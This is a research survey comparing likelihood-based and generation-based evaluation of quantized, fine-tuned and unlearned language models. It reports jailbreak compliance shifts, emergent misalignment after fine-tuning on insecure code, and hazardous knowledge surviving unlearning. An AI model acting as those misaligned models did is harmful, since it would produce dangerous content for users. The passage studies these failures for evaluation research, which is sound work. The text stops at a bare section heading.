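Some losses are too narrow to change an average much. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters on 429 rare English words. They used published files at several levels of compression in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. Each model had to write sentences containing a supplied word and, separately, define the word in one sentence.

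At about 2.6 bits per weight, Granite-4.0-H-1B still included the supplied word 89% of the time, down from 91%, but its share of correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%. It defined "dirge" correctly before quantization, but afterwards it could not define the word and wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Its loss on common words was much smaller, at 12%, and not statistically clear. Every model below 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of its correct definitions at its strongest compression, while most of those above 3 billion lost little.

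Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 47.6% for Granite and 44.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen2.5-7B lost only 3.6% of its definitions. Across nine sets of files, the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions had a rank correlation of 0.96, so perplexity ranked the models accurately by damage but was a poor measure of how large the damage was.

This gap could come from the readout or from the content of the tests. Ordinary text contains few rare words, and a likelihood score on correct definitions might have revealed the loss. Granite nearly passed the sentence task, which also used generated text, so using generated text was not enough to reveal the loss.

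### Tokens that greedy decoding can no longer produce

Quantization can also make a token impossible to generate, whatever the prompt. To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies its final activations *h* by that token's row of weights *w*ₜ in the output layer. Greedy decoding can choose the token only if some *h* makes *w*ₜ · *h* larger than every other logit. No such *h* exists when the row is a weighted average of other rows, because an average of logits can't exceed the largest of them. In the simplest case, rounding makes two rows identical, so their tokens always tie.

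Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, counted these "silenced" tokens. The original Llama-3.2-1B had none. One 8-bit version had 264, though its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 58.2% to 55.3% and its perplexity rose from 19.1 to 20.8. GPT-2 at 4 bits had no silenced tokens, but its perplexity rose from 51 to about 320,000, so neither perplexity nor the count of silenced tokens can replace the other.

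The practical harm at 8 bits seems small. Of Llama's 264 silenced tokens, 235 were reserved tokens that ordinary text doesn't use. In 32 million positions of Wikipedia text, a silenced token was never the correct next token for any of three 8-bit models. A 3-bit version of GPT-2 could no longer produce digits, and Pappalardo found 52 positions where the original model chose the correct digit and the quantized model couldn't choose it. But GPT-2 had already broken down at 4 bits.

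Silenced tokens are still the clearest case of a disagreement that comes from the readout alone. A silenced token keeps a nonzero probability, so sampling can produce it. Two tied tokens could even have a probability of 0.49 each. Scoring a supplied answer that contained one of them would reveal nothing unusual, but greedy decoding would have to choose between them by an arbitrary rule. Developers can avoid the problem by leaving the output layer at 16 bits, as AWQ does.

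### Recovered perplexity without recovered accuracy

Likelihood scores can also differ from each other. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, compressed Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to 3 bits and then trained a small correction for each of eight languages other than English. On average, the corrections reversed 63.5% of the rise in Qwen's perplexity and 69.1% of the rise in Llama's. On GlobalMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, they recovered only 28% and 17% of the lost accuracy. In Korean, for example, Qwen's accuracy had fallen from 50.0% to 28.1%, and the correction raised it to 35.9%.

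Thomas scored GlobalMMLU by log-likelihood, so this gap is between two likelihood scores and doesn't show how well the corrected models write. It fits the prediction that an intervention looks best on the measure its designers used, because Thomas trained the corrections to predict ordinary text. Thomas instead attributes the difference between the models to where the errors occur. Llama's largest errors were in its early and middle layers, and a small correction may not undo their effects on later layers.

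### Human ratings in other languages

Marchisio and colleagues compared automatic scores with the preferences of native speakers. Quantizing the 103-billion-parameter Command R+ to 4 bits lowered its automatic scores in Japanese by an average of 1.7%, but human raters reported a 16.0% drop on 150 difficult prompts.

The first percentage is a relative drop in test scores. The second describes how often raters preferred the quantized model's answer, and −16% means they preferred it 42% of the time instead of the 50% expected from equal models. With 150 prompts, chance would typically move the −16% by about 8 points, and on an easier set of prompts the raters slightly favored the quantized model in Japanese. When GPT-4 judged the answers to the difficult prompts, the loss was similar, at 15.3%, which makes a real decline more likely. Most of the automatic tests, including translation and math,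 also scored generated text, so the gap between their results and the raters' probably has more to do with the difficulty of the prompts and the quality of the writing than with likelihood scoring.

### Refusal

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured both likelihood and refusal on the same quantized models. The likelihood score was the average log-probability that each version assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. Kaya measured refusal with 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into helping with harmful requests. A judge model decided whether each reply did what the prompt asked. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts.

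| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Change in log-probability per token | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| Half of the 4-bit rounding error | −0.005 | −5.8 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | −0.032 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit, default | −0.038 | −10.3 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | −0.043 | −5.2 |
| 4-bit, MXFP4 | −0.069 | −16.0 |

The AWQ and default versions had almost the same likelihood loss, but only the default version's compliance clearly changed. In the second row, Kaya added half of the rounding error to the original weights. A perplexity check would probably miss a change of 0.005 nats per token, yet compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points. The 4-bit model's refusal rate on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 points, so the model hadn't simply become safer.

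Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya started its reply with eight tokens of a compliant answer, the default 4-bit version continued into harmful content 6.2 points more often than the original, according to the judge model. By Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. Many replies reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, and the judge often didn't count those as harmful. The MXFP4 version lost nearly twice as much likelihood as the default version, but its behavior didn't change.

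To test the noise explanation, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with shuffled or random ones of the same size. Across six such versions of each model, the average change in compliance was close to zero (−1.1 points for Llama and +0.4 for Qwen). The real errors had a consistent direction, and their effect grew roughly in proportion to their size. Symmetric noise may describe how quantization affects knowledge tests, but it doesn't explain these shifts in refusal. Because the likelihood score used harmless replies and the refusal score used harmful requests, some of the disagreement may come from the content rather than the scoring method.

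*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared multiple-choice accuracy with refusal of harmful medical requests. Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy better than any other model tested, but at 4 bits its refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found much larger drops. In 9 of 51 model versions, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality held steady or improved. The AWQ version of Llama-3.2-1B gained 8 points on a measure of similarity to reference answers but lost 62 points of refusal. Both scores came from generated text, so generation scoring can also miss a safety loss unless it tests the behavior in question.

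Even the refusal rate, as an average, can hide flips between refusal and compliance. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed a model's cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of its weights. With a 4-bit cache, the refusal rate of a Mistral 7B model fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the model complied with 20.2% of the requests it had previously refused. New refusals of other requests offset most of this new compliance.

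### Long reasoning

If small errors accumulate as a model writes, quantization should lower accuracy most on problems that need long reasoning. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that quantization lowered accuracy on hard problems, such as competition math, by up to four times as much as on easier ones. But harder problems usually need longer reasoning, so this doesn't show that the length causes the larger drop.

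*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that moderate compression, to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ, largely preserved both the accuracy and the length of reasoning. At 3 bits, models wrote longer reasoning and got more answers wrong. Across 28 combinations of model and quantization scheme, larger accuracy losses tended to come with larger increases in reasoning length. These results come from scoring generated answers and do not show whether a likelihood test would have predicted the losses, but the 4-bit result is evidence that errors do not accumulate rapidly in ordinary use.

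### Where the scores agree

With 8-bit weights and a careful quantization method, likelihood and generation scores usually both change little. GPTQ at 8 bits flipped at most 1.4% of MMLU answers in any model that Dutta and colleagues tested. Storing the weights of Command R+ in 8 bits lowered its automatic scores by 0.2% on average, and human raters did not consistently prefer either version across languages. Kadadekar found that refusal changed by less than 3 points in every GGUF version from the 4-bit Q4_K_M format up to 8 bits.

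This agreement holds for averages but not for individual replies. In Kaya's test with prefilled replies, 7% to 35% of the 8-bit models' replies matched the original word for word, depending on the model. The judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points.

The scores also agree when quantization ruins a model. At about 2.6 bits per weight, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 9 to 21,797, and the model could neither define the rare words nor use them in a sentence.

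## Experiments on fine-tuned models

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on one narrow bad task starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model was then given a set of ordinary questions, and 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model.

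Researchers usually measure this effect by sampling answers and having a judge model grade them. Few published studies also measure it by likelihood, and none of the studies below reports both scores on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning.

### Emergent misalignment measured both ways

Haseeb and Tahir (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct three times, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. For the likelihood score, each prompt *x* had a fixed aligned response *y*ᵃ and a fixed misaligned response *y*ᵐ. A response's score under model *M*, written *q*_M(*y* | *x*), is its average log-probability per token, as in full-answer scoring.

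The margin for the misaligned response, and its change from the original model *B*, are

*S*_M = *q*_M(*y*ᵐ | *x*) − *q*_M(*y*ᵃ | *x*) and Δ*S* = *S*_M − *S*_B.

A positive Δ*S* means that fine-tuning raised the misaligned response's score relative to the aligned one. For the generation score, the researchers sampled answers at temperature 1 and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence.

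| Measure | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Δ*S*, 50 discovery pairs | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Average Δ*S*, 10 validation pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Misaligned answers, 168 other prompts | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| Average margin *S*_M, 9 test pairs | −0.009 | 0.013 | −0.022 |
| Misaligned answers, same 9 test prompts | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |

Both measures show misalignment in all three models, and the finance model has the highest value in every row. The measures differ on how far apart the models are. On the validation pairs, the finance model's Δ*S* is only 2% higher than the other two models', but it wrote misaligned answers over a quarter more often. On the nine test prompts, the fixed responses are almost tied on average, but the models wrote misaligned answers 39% to 51% of the time.

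The two scores agreed better on the effect of an intervention. Haseeb and Tahir identified five attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in each model that seemed to drive the misalignment. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from the original model cut misaligned answers by 38.2 points for finance, 30.6 for sports and 16.0 for medical. Switching off the same heads lowered the likelihood margin by 0.148, 0.110 and 0.066. The models ranked in the same order on both measures, but with only three models, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six.

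### Why the likelihood shift is not a rate

Haseeb and Tahir state that Δ*S* does not directly estimate generated misalignment. One reason is that it compares only two exact texts out of the many a model could write. If both texts are 100 tokens long, a Δ*S* of 0.45 means that fine-tuning multiplied the odds of the misaligned text relative to the aligned one by *e*⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹. The model could still be extremely unlikely to write either text.

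The subtraction also hides how the likelihood of each response changed. Δ*S* can be positive even if fine-tuning made both responses less likely. Two of the steering vectors that Pres and colleagues tested also made both responses less likely.

The margin depends on how predictable each text's wording is, so a margin of zero doesn't mark the point where a model becomes misaligned. On one test prompt the margin was between 0.50 and 0.62 in all three models, and on another it was between −0.29 and −0.38. This difference between prompts is far larger than the differences between the models' averages. Subtracting the original model's margin removes much of the effect of wording, but the paper doesn't give that margin for the nine prompts where it reports both scores.

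All the fixed responses came from the medical model. The finance model's misalignment may appear in other kinds of text, which these pairs would not cover.

### Likelihood also rises on harmless text

A higher probability of harmful text isn't specific to misaligned models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned version after further training on insecure code. Each model was shown an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The insecure-code model and the base model both gave this answer a much higher probability than the instruction-tuned model did.

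Comparison with harmless text makes that result a less clear sign of misalignment. For 400 examples from each of nine datasets, Giordani also computed the log-probability of the complete answer and the average entropy of the next-token probabilities along it. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. The table shows four of the datasets.

| Answers scored | Log-probability, instruction-tuned | Log-probability, insecure code | Entropy, instruction-tuned | Entropy, insecure code |
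|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (harmless) | −77.5 | −33.9 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Alpaca (harmless) | −123.9 | −81.9 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| Toxic replies | −235.3 | −164.7 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Implicitly toxic replies | −187.1 | −100.9 | 1.30 | 1.60 |

Training on insecure code brought the model's log-probability closer to zero by 32% to 57% on the four harmless datasets, and by 11% to 46% on the four harmful datasets it hadn't been trained on. Giordani found no significant difference between the harmless and harmful text. An evaluator who scored only harmful answers would have seen a large increase and could have attributed all of it to misalignment.

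Giordani argues that training on insecure code eroded the model's earlier alignment training and moved it back toward the base model. The probabilities fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which instruction training may lower the probability a model assigns to text it didn't write, and further training on almost any such text might reverse this. Testing which explanation is right would require a model trained on secure code, which the analysis doesn't include. The analysis also doesn't report a rate of misaligned answers to compare with the probabilities.

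Betley and colleagues trained such a control. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on either secure or insecure code and scored it every 10 training steps, using both sampled answers to open questions and the log-probability of misaligned choices. The log-probabilities changed rapidly at first in both groups. The groups separated only after about 40 steps, when the log-probabilities kept rising for insecure code but leveled off or fell for secure code. A likelihood test at step 30 that used only the original model for comparison would therefore have shown a change even in the harmless models.

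### Incoherent answers in the generation score

Fine-tuning can also distort the generation score, because many fine-tuned models give some incoherent answers. Most studies of emergent misalignment discard these answers before computing the misalignment rate. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. The share of coherent answers fell on average in every model, by as much as 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. The researchers warn that the remaining answers may be a skewed sample.

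Haseeb and Tahir instead kept incoherent answers in the total. Of the medical model's 144 answers to the nine test prompts, 56 were misaligned, which gives their 38.9%. Only 109 of the answers were coherent, and dividing by that number, as is more common, would give 51.4% for the same text.

Harmless fine-tuning can make a model give misaligned answers a few percent of the time. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested models fine-tuned on odd but benign preferences. Of their coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Another team had reported 4.0% for a model trained on insecure code. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence of misalignment unless the evaluator also tests a model fine-tuned on benign data.

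Results also depend on which questions the models are asked. In the experiments of Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0% on the eight standard questions, but their answers became more discriminatory on prompts designed to test for discrimination. Both results come from judged text, so the choice between likelihood and generation scoring can't explain the difference. The newest models in the study, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least overall. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed at all, possibly because the fine-tuning method left many of its layers partly untouched.

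Even a reliably measured rate may not describe a stable trait. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was.

Sometimes the usual generation test produces answers that can't be graded. Betley and colleagues found that a base model trained on code answered every question with code, including questions about its wishes and opinions, so they had to rewrite the questions as part of a web application.

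### Short answers after training on facts

Ordinary training on harmless facts can also damage a model's written answers while a likelihood score barely changes. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and short answers about either engineering or biomedicine, then tested the models' general ability on five benchmarks.

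| Benchmark | Readout | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | Generated text | −44.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | Generated text | −36.0 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | Generated text | −30.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Generated text | −28.0 |
| MMLU | Option probabilities | −0.4 |

The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models had learned to be brief. The median reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter in all lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." On BIG-Bench Hard, the grading software couldn't extract an answer from 45% of replies, up from 6%.

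An evaluator who ran only MMLU would have concluded that fine-tuning did almost no harm. But the benchmarks test different skills, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the scoring method. An MMLU answer is a single letter, which suits a model that has learned to be brief, so MMLU scores might have held up just as well if the models had written the letter themselves. The gap more likely arises because the other tests need longer replies or close attention to instructions.

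Shi and colleagues also prevented most of the damage. They had each original model answer general instructions once, then trained the fine-tuned version to keep its probabilities on those answers close to the original's. This reduced the average drop in score across all five benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models still learned the new facts.

### Safety tests after training on letters and yes/no answers

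The same kind of damage can make a safety test misleading. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks, including ARC science questions, where every training answer is a single letter, and BoolQ, a reading test where every answer is True or False. They then gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests and had Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, grade the replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard marked as harmful, for the version of each model that was most accurate on its training task.

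| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ARC | After BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The jumps for the two Qwen models after ARC may overstate their loss of safety. When the researchers read the replies, they found that many were single characters unrelated to the request, and Llama Guard had marked many of these as unsafe. Llama Guard also marked "FALSE" as unsafe when a Llama model trained on BoolQ gave that reply to a user who claimed to have murdered a friend and asked how to destroy the evidence. Qwen3-4B's fall from 27.0% to 5.2% after BoolQ also calls for caution, since a model that replies with one word could look safer without having become more willing to refuse.

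This reverses the usual assumption that generation scoring is the safer choice because it measures what users see. The generated text still shows accurately what a user would get, and a reply of just "C" does not help anyone commit a crime. But the grade on that letter is not evidence that the model has become more willing to help. The model can still use the format it trained on, as shown by Qwen3-4B, where accuracy on ARC rose from 78.2% to 86.9%. Likelihood scoring of safety questions in that format could therefore reveal more about the model's choices than grading its replies to open requests.

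Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend either rewriting the safety questions in the trained format or always reporting the perplexity of the generated replies. They computed this perplexity with GPT-2, so a likelihood score from a second model served as a check on the generation score. Versions of Qwen3-4B whose replies had higher perplexity also tended to have higher harmfulness rates. Rewriting the questions can change the result, because a model may choose a harmful option from a list even if it would refuse the same request in an open conversation. An evaluator who wants to cover both uses therefore has to test both formats.

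Incoherence can also make a safety fix look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA, which adjusts the fine-tuning changes to preserve the model's earlier safety training, lowered the harmfulness rate of the ARC-trained Qwen3-4B from 48.7% to between 4.5% and 5.8%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model was writing full sentences again, not because it was refusing again.

However, training on option letters can also degrade likelihood scores. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), fine-tuning on the lettered survey answers of OpinionQA raised the entropy of a model's MMLU answers and lowered its recall of the correct ones on almost all of the 15 topics shown. The paper suggests that this training disrupted the model's use of option letters in other subjects. Fine-tuning can therefore degrade both likelihood and generation scores, and a stable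 letter score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a stable one on another.

Lighter training seems to do much less harm. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, trained GLM4-9B for one pass over multiple-choice questions, then tested it on the same kinds of questions in several formats, always grading generated answers. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.2%, while open-ended accuracy stayed at 26.6%. On BIG-Bench Hard, open-ended accuracy fell only from 23.4% to 22.3%. When the training set presented every question in four formats, open-ended accuracy on the main test rose to 34.2%, so developers may be able to avoid much of the problem by varying answer formats in training.

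## Experiments on unlearned models

Evaluators want unlearning to lower a model's score on the forget set, but the score can fall either because the model has lost the knowledge or because it can no longer write a sensible answer to anything. Letter scoring often gives the same result in both cases, even when the models' written answers look completely different.

### The WMDP test

Most studies of unlearning dangerous knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 questions with four options each. It has 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*). Researchers want accuracy on WMDP to fall toward 25%, the score expected from guessing, while accuracy on MMLU stays the same.

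Letter scoring is still the usual way to determine an unlearned model's answer. Both *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) and *EvoMU* (2026) take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, and *EvoMU* reports one minus the accuracy as its forgetting score. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses the LM Evaluation Harness and also treats lower accuracy as more successful forgetting.

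A model can beat the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology. According to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a model that always chose the longest option would answer 42% of the biosecurity questions correctly. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually correct. A small Gemma model answered 172 questions correctly under all 24 orderings of the options, and it still did so for 39 of them when the prompt left out the question.

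WMDP is also a poor measure of whether a model would share what it knows. Epifantsev and colleagues gave each question, with and without the options, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had been unlearned. When the prompt listed the options and asked for a letter, the most probable next token was almost always a letter, mainly because of that instruction. This held even for questions that Llama had refused in at least six of ten open-ended attempts, and the models answered such questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused. An unlearning method that teaches a model to refuse could therefore work well in conversation but appear to fail on WMDP.

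### How NPO and RMU work

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a study first released in 2025 and revised for a conference in February 2027, describe the structure that most unlearning methods share. Training minimizes

forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The forget loss pushes the model away from the forget set, the retain loss penalizes damage to everything else, and λ sets the balance between them.

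Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the forget set's text. Let *r* be the probability that the current model assigns to a text, divided by the probability that the original model assigned to it. NPO's forget loss can then be written as

(2/β) log(1 + *r*^β).

The NPO loss shrinks toward zero as the text becomes less probable. Gradient ascent, an older method, pushes the text's log-probability down with constant force and often ruins the model. NPO starts with the same force but pushes less as the probability falls, and the constant β controls how soon. At β = 0.1, the force has halved once the text is about 59,000 times less probable than it was before unlearning. The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

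Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget set. Its forget loss is

‖*h*(*x*) − *c* · *u*‖²,

where *h*(*x*) stands for the activations in a middle layer when the model reads the text *x*, *u* is a random vector and *c* sets its length. As training pulls the activations toward the same random vector whatever the text is about, the later layers lose the information they need to continue it.

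NPO acts directly on the output probabilities that likelihood scoring measures, whereas RMU's forget loss doesn't use them. If the forget set is ordinary text, neither method trains on option letters, so any change in the letter score is a side effect.

### Twelve methods on one model

Fan and colleagues applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biosecurity text as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They tested each resulting model with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Each open-ended prompt began with two worked examples of a short reply, and a separate entailment model checked whether the tested model's reply implied the correct answer. The table gives the share of replies that passed this check.

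| What the method does | Share of open answers that imply the correct one |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.70 |
| Lowers the probability of forget-set text | GradDiff 0.03, NPO 0.02, SimNPO 0.00, NPO+SAM 0.00, NPO+IRM 0.00 |
| Alters internal representations | RMU+LAT 0.21, RR 0.18, RMU 0.16, TAR 0.00 |
| Trains the model to decline or plead ignorance | ELM 0.38, DPO 0.24, IDK+AP 0.07 |

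NPO and RMU scored 28% and 27% on multiple choice, but RMU's open answers implied the correct answer eight times as often as NPO's. The choice of grader doesn't explain the gap. Switching to a larger entailment model changed no score by more than 0.02, and GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, scored NPO at 0.01 and RMU at 0.12.

NPO's better entailment scores don't show that it is the better method, because gibberish implies nothing, so a model that can't write scores a perfect zero. On one question about virus research, the original model chose B, the correct answer, and both unlearned models chose D. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate", and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone". Both models would pass a multiple-choice test and an entailment test on this question, with identical results.

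The logits may explain why NPO and RMU score alike on multiple choice. NPO lowered the logits of all four letters to similar values, far below those of the malformed tokens the model generated. RMU left the logits closer to the original model's but changed the letters' ranking. Letter scoring can't distinguish these cases, but the letters' total probability would show that the NPO model was no longer meaningfully choosing an option.

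Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B and added tests of general ability.

| Test of Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| WMDP, open answers (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K, written math solutions | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval, following written instructions | 0.14 | 0.45 |

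The NPO model answered 72% of MMLU questions correctly but solved none of the GSM8K school math problems, which require written answers. The two benchmarks test different skills, so readout may not account for the entire gap. But an unlearned model can do well on GSM8K, since the RMU model scored 90%. The methods also rank in opposite order in the two WMDP rows, though the differences are small.

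It is unclear how much the question format changed between the two WMDP tests. In the example above, the original model's open answer was "B. Re-creating dangerous pathogens", which suggests the prompt still listed the options. If so, the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the readout. A model could then score about 0.25 on the open test by copying an option at random, so Qwen's scores of 0.28 and 0.34 would be evidence of very little remaining knowledge.

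A low score on both tests still doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. When the researchers fine-tuned the NPO version of Qwen on unrelated tasks, such as school math and sentiment classification, its WMDP score rose from 0.36 to between 0.53 and 0.70. None of these tasks teaches biosecurity, so much of the knowledge must have remained in the weights. The RMU version stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 after the same fine-tuning. Retraining on the forget set itself, however, raised the RMU version's score to 0.79, compared with 0.69 for NPO.

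Methods that train a model to decline scored worst on multiple choice, as we would expect from the experiments of Epifantsev and colleagues. Fan and colleagues argue that this has given such methods an undeservedly poor reputation. DPO, for example, cut the share of correct open answers from 0.70 to 0.24 while keeping the model's scores on GSM8K and IFEval close to the original's. Judging DPO by its multiple-choice score may underrate it for a developer who only needs a deployed model to withhold the answers. This doesn't apply if the developer plans to release the weights, because others could train the refusals away.

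### How to count malformed answers

An evaluator who asks an unlearned model to answer with a letter has to decide what to do when the model writes something else. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to show how much this decision matters. Jang, Hossain and colleagues tested an RMU version of Zephyr-7B on the 1,273 biosecurity questions. The original model scored 66.5%.

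The unlearned model's most probable next token was one of the four letters on only 36.9% of the questions (about 470). That letter was correct on 38.7% of those (182). The counts in the table are reconstructed from the published percentages.

| Treatment of the 803 malformed answers | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 182 / 1,273 | 14.3% |
| Give each the value of a guess | (182 + 0.25 × 803) / 1,273 | 30.1% |
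| Use the most probable of the four letters | (183 + 202) / 1,273 | 30.2% |
| Leave them out | 182 / 470 | 38.7% |

All four figures describe the same model on the same prompts. The first measures how often a user who asks for a letter would get the right one. It is well below chance, but that doesn't mean the model knows less than someone guessing. The last figure, 38.7% of 470 answers, is far above chance but may not reflect surviving knowledge. A model that always picked the longest option would do slightly better, and the questions with well-formed answers may have been easier than the rest. To check whether they were easier, we would need the original model's accuracy on the same 470 questions.

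The third row shows letter scoring. On the malformed answers, where the model failed to produce an option letter, the most probable letter was correct 25.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. This is evidence against the idea that RMU only garbles the output and leaves the model's knowledge intact, although it applies only to knowledge that would show up in the ranking of the letters.

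Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods and found a strong correlation between accuracy measured from the logits of the answer letters and accuracy measured from the output. They concluded that the logits are not meaningfully more informative than the output, which seems to contradict most studies in this field.

For RMU, much of this agreement follows from the scoring rules. Both readouts must return the same answer whenever the most probable token is a letter, so they can disagree only on malformed answers. (The one-question difference between 182 and 183 presumably comes from a software detail.) The researchers' main comparison scored malformed answers at 25%, and letter scoring happened to give 25.2% on the same questions. If the researchers had counted malformed answers as wrong, the two readouts' overall scores would have differed by 16 points.

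Rephrasing the questions shows the same dependence. When the researchers rewrote the questions as conversations, the share of well-formed answers fell to 22.7%, and the share of all questions answered correctly in the output fell from 14.3% to 9.4%. Letter scoring gave 28.9%, almost the same as before. An evaluator who counted malformed answers as wrong could have concluded that the model knew less about biology in conversation, when it had mostly stopped producing letters.

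The agreement is more informative for ELM, which trains a model to respond to dangerous subjects as a novice would. The ELM version of Zephyr-7B gave well-formed answers about 90% of the time and scored around 30%. When the researchers placed unrelated text before the questions, accuracy rose to 57.3% in the generated output and 57.1% by letter scoring. Neither readout revealed the knowledge with the plain prompt, but both did with the altered one, so the prompt mattered far more than the readout for this model.

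### Adding "I don't know" to the options

Four-option tests force a choice, so they can't show whether an unlearned model would prefer not to answer. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biosecurity questions and compared the probabilities of the options' full texts.

| Model | Chose one of the four answers | Chose "I don't know" |
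|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| RMU | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| NPO | about 6% | 94.2% |

The NPO model gave garbled written answers, not the polite admissions of ignorance that the NPO result might suggest. When asked an open question about where contaminated peanuts come from, it produced strings of symbols followed by an instruction to write a product description for a kitchen appliance. Another answer had placeholder characters where the facts should have been.

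Likelihood scoring can produce this result even if the model has no tendency to say that it doesn't know. NPO lowers the probability of text about biosecurity, and the fifth option is the only one that isn't about biosecurity. It can score highest only because the other four have lost more probability. The test is therefore good evidence that NPO has made the model avoid the subject's vocabulary, which is how Reisizadeh and colleagues use it, but it doesn't predict what the model would write to a user.

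The fifth option also helps to interpret a score near 25% on the standard four-option questions. The NPO model scored 26% on these, which could mean that it processed the options but lacked the knowledge to identify the right one. Its 94.2% preference for the fifth option makes it more likely that the comparison among the other four was close to meaningless.

Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that a model may choose the wrong option and still reveal hazardous information in its explanation. Letter scoring misses this leakage because it counts only the chosen option. They therefore also had a judge model grade free answers, and found that models unlearned with RMU leaked more when they repeatedly sampled answers to the same question.

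### Three readouts that disagree about the better method

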